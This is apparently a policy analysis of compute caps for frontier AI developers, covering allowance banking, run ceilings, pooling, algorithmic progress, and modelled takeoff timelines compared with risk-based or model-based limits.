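Suppose that equal developers pool their compute without any technical loss. Each stays within its own limits throughout.

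| Developers sharing the 80 fleet-day run | Bank of 5.5 each | Nested windows |
|---|---|---|
| One | 497 days | 449 days |
| Two | 230 days | 128 days |
| Three | 141 days | 85 days |
| Six | 52 days | 43 days |

Nested windows do especially badly. Two developers have 110 fleet-days a year between them, so only the looser 14-day limit constrains them, not the annual limit that makes a single developer wait.

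Real developers would lose some of this advantage, since training one model across several companies' data centers is hard and rivals may not trust one another with their methods. They could still divide the work more simply, with one company generating training data and another running experiments. A company that does only part of the research might not look like a frontier developer.

The run ceiling is the best protection against pooling because it applies to the model, regardless of whose allowance the compute comes from. A 25 fleet-day limit forbids the run whether one developer or six take part. Alternatively, the regulator could count the whole of a joint run against every participant's allowance, so that six developers sharing the run would be no faster than one. This would be harsh if the joint model replaced six separate ones, since that might reduce racing between developers. The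 regulator could therefore reserve the power to approve a shared project.

The effect of a cap also depends on company structure. Calero warns that company-level caps give developers a reason to split into several entities. Splitting in two doubles a fixed allowance unless the regulator adds affiliates together, but it gains nothing under a percentage cap, since 15% of each half is 15% of the whole. Under a percentage cap, developers gain by merging. A developer that took over an equally large fleet used to serve customers would double its research allowance without adding any chips to the industry. At a steady rate, it could then finish the run in 267 days, just within nine months.

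Some sharing needs no agreement. Calero notes that progress also spreads through published research and from one leading company to another, so capping each company slows the whole field by less than it slows any one of them. Trailing companies may not reach their caps and can catch up while the leaders are slowed.

### Steady compute and rising capability

A developer can keep its compute steady and still speed up, because each fleet-day achieves more as algorithms improve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in a December 2026 essay that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in model capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay. Kaplan thinks a developer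 could remain at the frontier without using more than that in any one run, even if nothing limited its internal research.

A legislator might naturally set the run ceiling at 10^26 FLOP, the number California's and New York's AI laws use to identify frontier models, but that ceiling would have permitted most of the year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one poster calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply adds that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

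A ceiling could quickly become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After two years, the developer can match the 80 fleet-day model with 20 fleet-days, which is under the ceiling. At a steady 15%, this takes 133 days with a constant fleet, or about a month if the fleet has also doubled each year, compared with 533 days at the start. Both the halving and the doubling are assumptions.

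The assumption also leaves out the effect of the cap on the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour is unchanged, cutting research compute from 64% of the fleet to 15% lowers the rate of progress to 52% of what it would have been. Kaplan's finding is therefore a stronger argument against limiting the size of a run than against limiting research as a whole.

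Some evidence suggests that limits on scale also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested past innovations at different amounts of compute. When the results were extrapolated to runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, innovations that helped equally at every scale accounted for less than 10% of the total improvement. Two that helped far more in larger runs accounted for 91%. They were the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Calero similarly argues that reasoning models would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Neither point shows how much a ceiling would matter now, when developers have many more ideas to try within a given amount of compute.

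Progress can also change speed when developers find a new way to use compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5. An inspector would not have seen a surge in the compute logs that explained this difference unless the logs separated reinforcement learning from other training.

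Loss has also fallen faster recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A loss curve can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, so it doesn't show how a steady allowance would have changed the trend.

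Surges are less alarming in one respect, because capability doesn't rise in proportion to compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, because extra experiments add less and less. A developer that went from using 15% of its fleet to all of it would use 6.7 times as much compute, but its research would move only about 2.6 times as fast. If it used its whole annual allowance in a 55-day burst, it would make only 39% of the progress it would make by spreading the same allowance evenly over the year.

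A developer interested in general research progress therefore has good reason to spread out its compute use, and a defender of loose averaging can fairly say that most developers won't surge. A large training run whose methods are already settled is the exception, because its compute contributes fully whenever it is used, and finishing early may be very valuable. A frontier run is therefore a harder test of a rule than a year of ordinary experiments. Developers can also save outside the rule by stockpiling chips, data and unreleased models.

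### When the delay arrives

The AI Futures Project raises a more basic objection to percentage caps in its August plan: limiting compute to a constant share adds most of the extra time while capabilities are relatively low, when time is least useful. A month is worth more near the end because later models are more dangerous and can also do more of the safety work.

Gan's model makes it possible to put numbers on this. It covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over the period, and its pace is

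dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is the total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ(F) is the research productivity of the current model. At the end of the period research is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, makes that productivity grow exponentially with F. With half of all compute in capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

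The next table applies this equation to two limits. One cuts the share from 50% to 15% and holds it there, and the other fixes research compute at 15% of the fleet's original size.

| Part of the capability gain | Full speed (months) | Constant 15% share (months) | Fixed amount (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 5.2 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
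| Last quarter | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Whole period | 18.0 | 25.4 | 57.8 |

The constant share delays the end by 7.4 months, and 5.7 of those months fall in the first quarter of the gain. The last quarter, where AI systems are most capable, lasts only about six days longer because the fleet keeps growing during the delay. By the end, the capped developer has so much more compute at each level of capability that it moves at 84% of full speed.

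A fixed amount spreads the delay much more evenly, but it isn't a realistic policy on these assumptions. By the end of the period, the industry's compute would have grown almost 800-fold, and capability research would be using about 0.02% of it. Gan also bars the regulator from delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, to represent the danger that a rival overtakes. The constant share stays well within that limit, but the fixed amount exceeds it.

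Without lengthening the delay, a regulator could shift more of the time to where it is more useful. If the developer went at full speed until halfway through the gain and then dropped to about 2.5% of compute, it would finish on the same date as under a constant 15%, and would spend ten months in the second half instead of three and a half. However, somebody would have to recognise the halfway point when it comes, and a legislature would have to enforce a far harsher limit just when research is most valuable.

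These figures are forecasts that depend on their assumptions. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the delay would be ten months, with about two-thirds of it in the first quarter. The figures also aren't directly comparable with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, which comes from a different model. The general pattern is more reliable than any one number because it depends only on compute growing and research speeding up as models improve.

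Faster progress late in the run also reduces how much compute can safely be banked. Savings worth 36 days' allowance are a small share of a year's compute, but they roughly double what is available in a final quarter that lasts about 37 days. In Gan's model, a developer that saved this much for the final quarter would complete it in about 23 days. A law could therefore cancel or freeze savings once models passed a set capability threshold. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes pacing that begins only when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, and such a rule could also freeze savings.

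Gan's own results are less favourable to slowing research than the AI Futures Project's argument. In the main scenario, the probability of losing human control is 75% at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it keeps dangerous models in use for longer at each level.

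The comparison depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64%, taking compute for safety from research gives up less than the alternative, even if customers could use all the compute that a finished frontier frees. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The probabilities come from judgments about risk, not data, so they are best used to compare policies.

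Gan also compares constant-share rules chosen with and without knowing how productive safety research will be, and finds that committing early to a rule has little downside unless safety research also advances capabilities. This finding doesn't support constant shares over shares that change over time, because both sides of the comparison use constant shares.

### The case for looser limits

Developers have good reasons to want to choose when they use compute. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. When customers need fewer chips, research is the obvious use for the rest. A tight limit could leave those chips idle or push the developer to use them for work it values less.

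But the same description also weakens the argument, because Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so chips that a cap frees from research can usually serve customers. The loss is greater where a company has leased or built equipment that suits only training, a risk disclosed in its accounts. Short drops in customer demand are also small relative to the limits in these rules. If customers used 10% less of the fleet for three weeks, moving the spare chips into research would use 2.1 fleet-days of allowance. A bank with a limit of 5.5 fleet-days could cover that if it were at least 40% full.

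Flexibility on a larger scale is harder to defend, because it lets a developer concentrate a year's compute on one model. A developer might object that a run stretched over 497 days is useless, since better methods would overtake it before it finished. That is probably true, so under the strict designs the developer would train a smaller model. Whether this is a drawback or the purpose of the law depends on how dangerous one expects the larger model to be.

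### The case for limiting models or risk

Others accept the need for a limit but would not put it on compute. The AI Futures Project ultimately wants a ceiling on risk, enforced by independent assessors with the same access as employees. Its plan gives the example of keeping each company below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. A developer under such a rule would benefit from using a safer but less efficient algorithm, or from withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving, while a compute allowance does not reward either choice. Averaging would also matter less, since a developer could not use a period of low risk to justify exceeding the ceiling later.

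However, the same plan acknowledges that risk assessments are subjective, that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit applies to every company in the same way, and a breach is easier to prove. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another companion to Gan's paper, examines when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a latest date for each advance. Whether a regulator can do so depends on how productive safety research will be, which nobody yet knows.

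Limits on the models themselves avoid some of this subjectivity. The AI Futures Project calculates that a rule confining AI research to models at least nine months old would do the opposite of a compute share, allowing faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss also target capability more directly. Kaplan objects that such limits miss gains from reinforcement learning, that a developer could worsen its measured loss at almost no commercial cost, and that the limits might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Larsen and colleagues still support loss limits as one part of a larger system.

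Each instrument also lets developers save up something different. Larsen and colleagues observe that a cap on models leaves developers with unused algorithms, a waiting period with unused AI capability, and a compute cap with compute they can move back into research. A regulator can see a banked allowance in a ledger and limit, discount or cancel it, but nobody can measure a stock of unpublished algorithms as precisely.

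The regulator would still have to track compute under a limit on models. Lifland argues that almost any restriction on AI research, even one that doesn't mention compute, needs verified accounts of compute, because a developer could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. The daily logs needed for a rolling window or a small bank would also help enforce those other rules.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest limits and move to risk assessments once assessors were ready. Larsen and Dean see the year their cap might gain as time to put something more durable in place. A compute allowance may therefore last only a year or two, and long averaging periods work worst in a law that short. If a calendar-year cap were in force for two years, a developer could fit the whole frontier run around the one New Year boundary by using both years' allowances. With a three-year allowance,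 the law would expire before anyone had added up the compute used.
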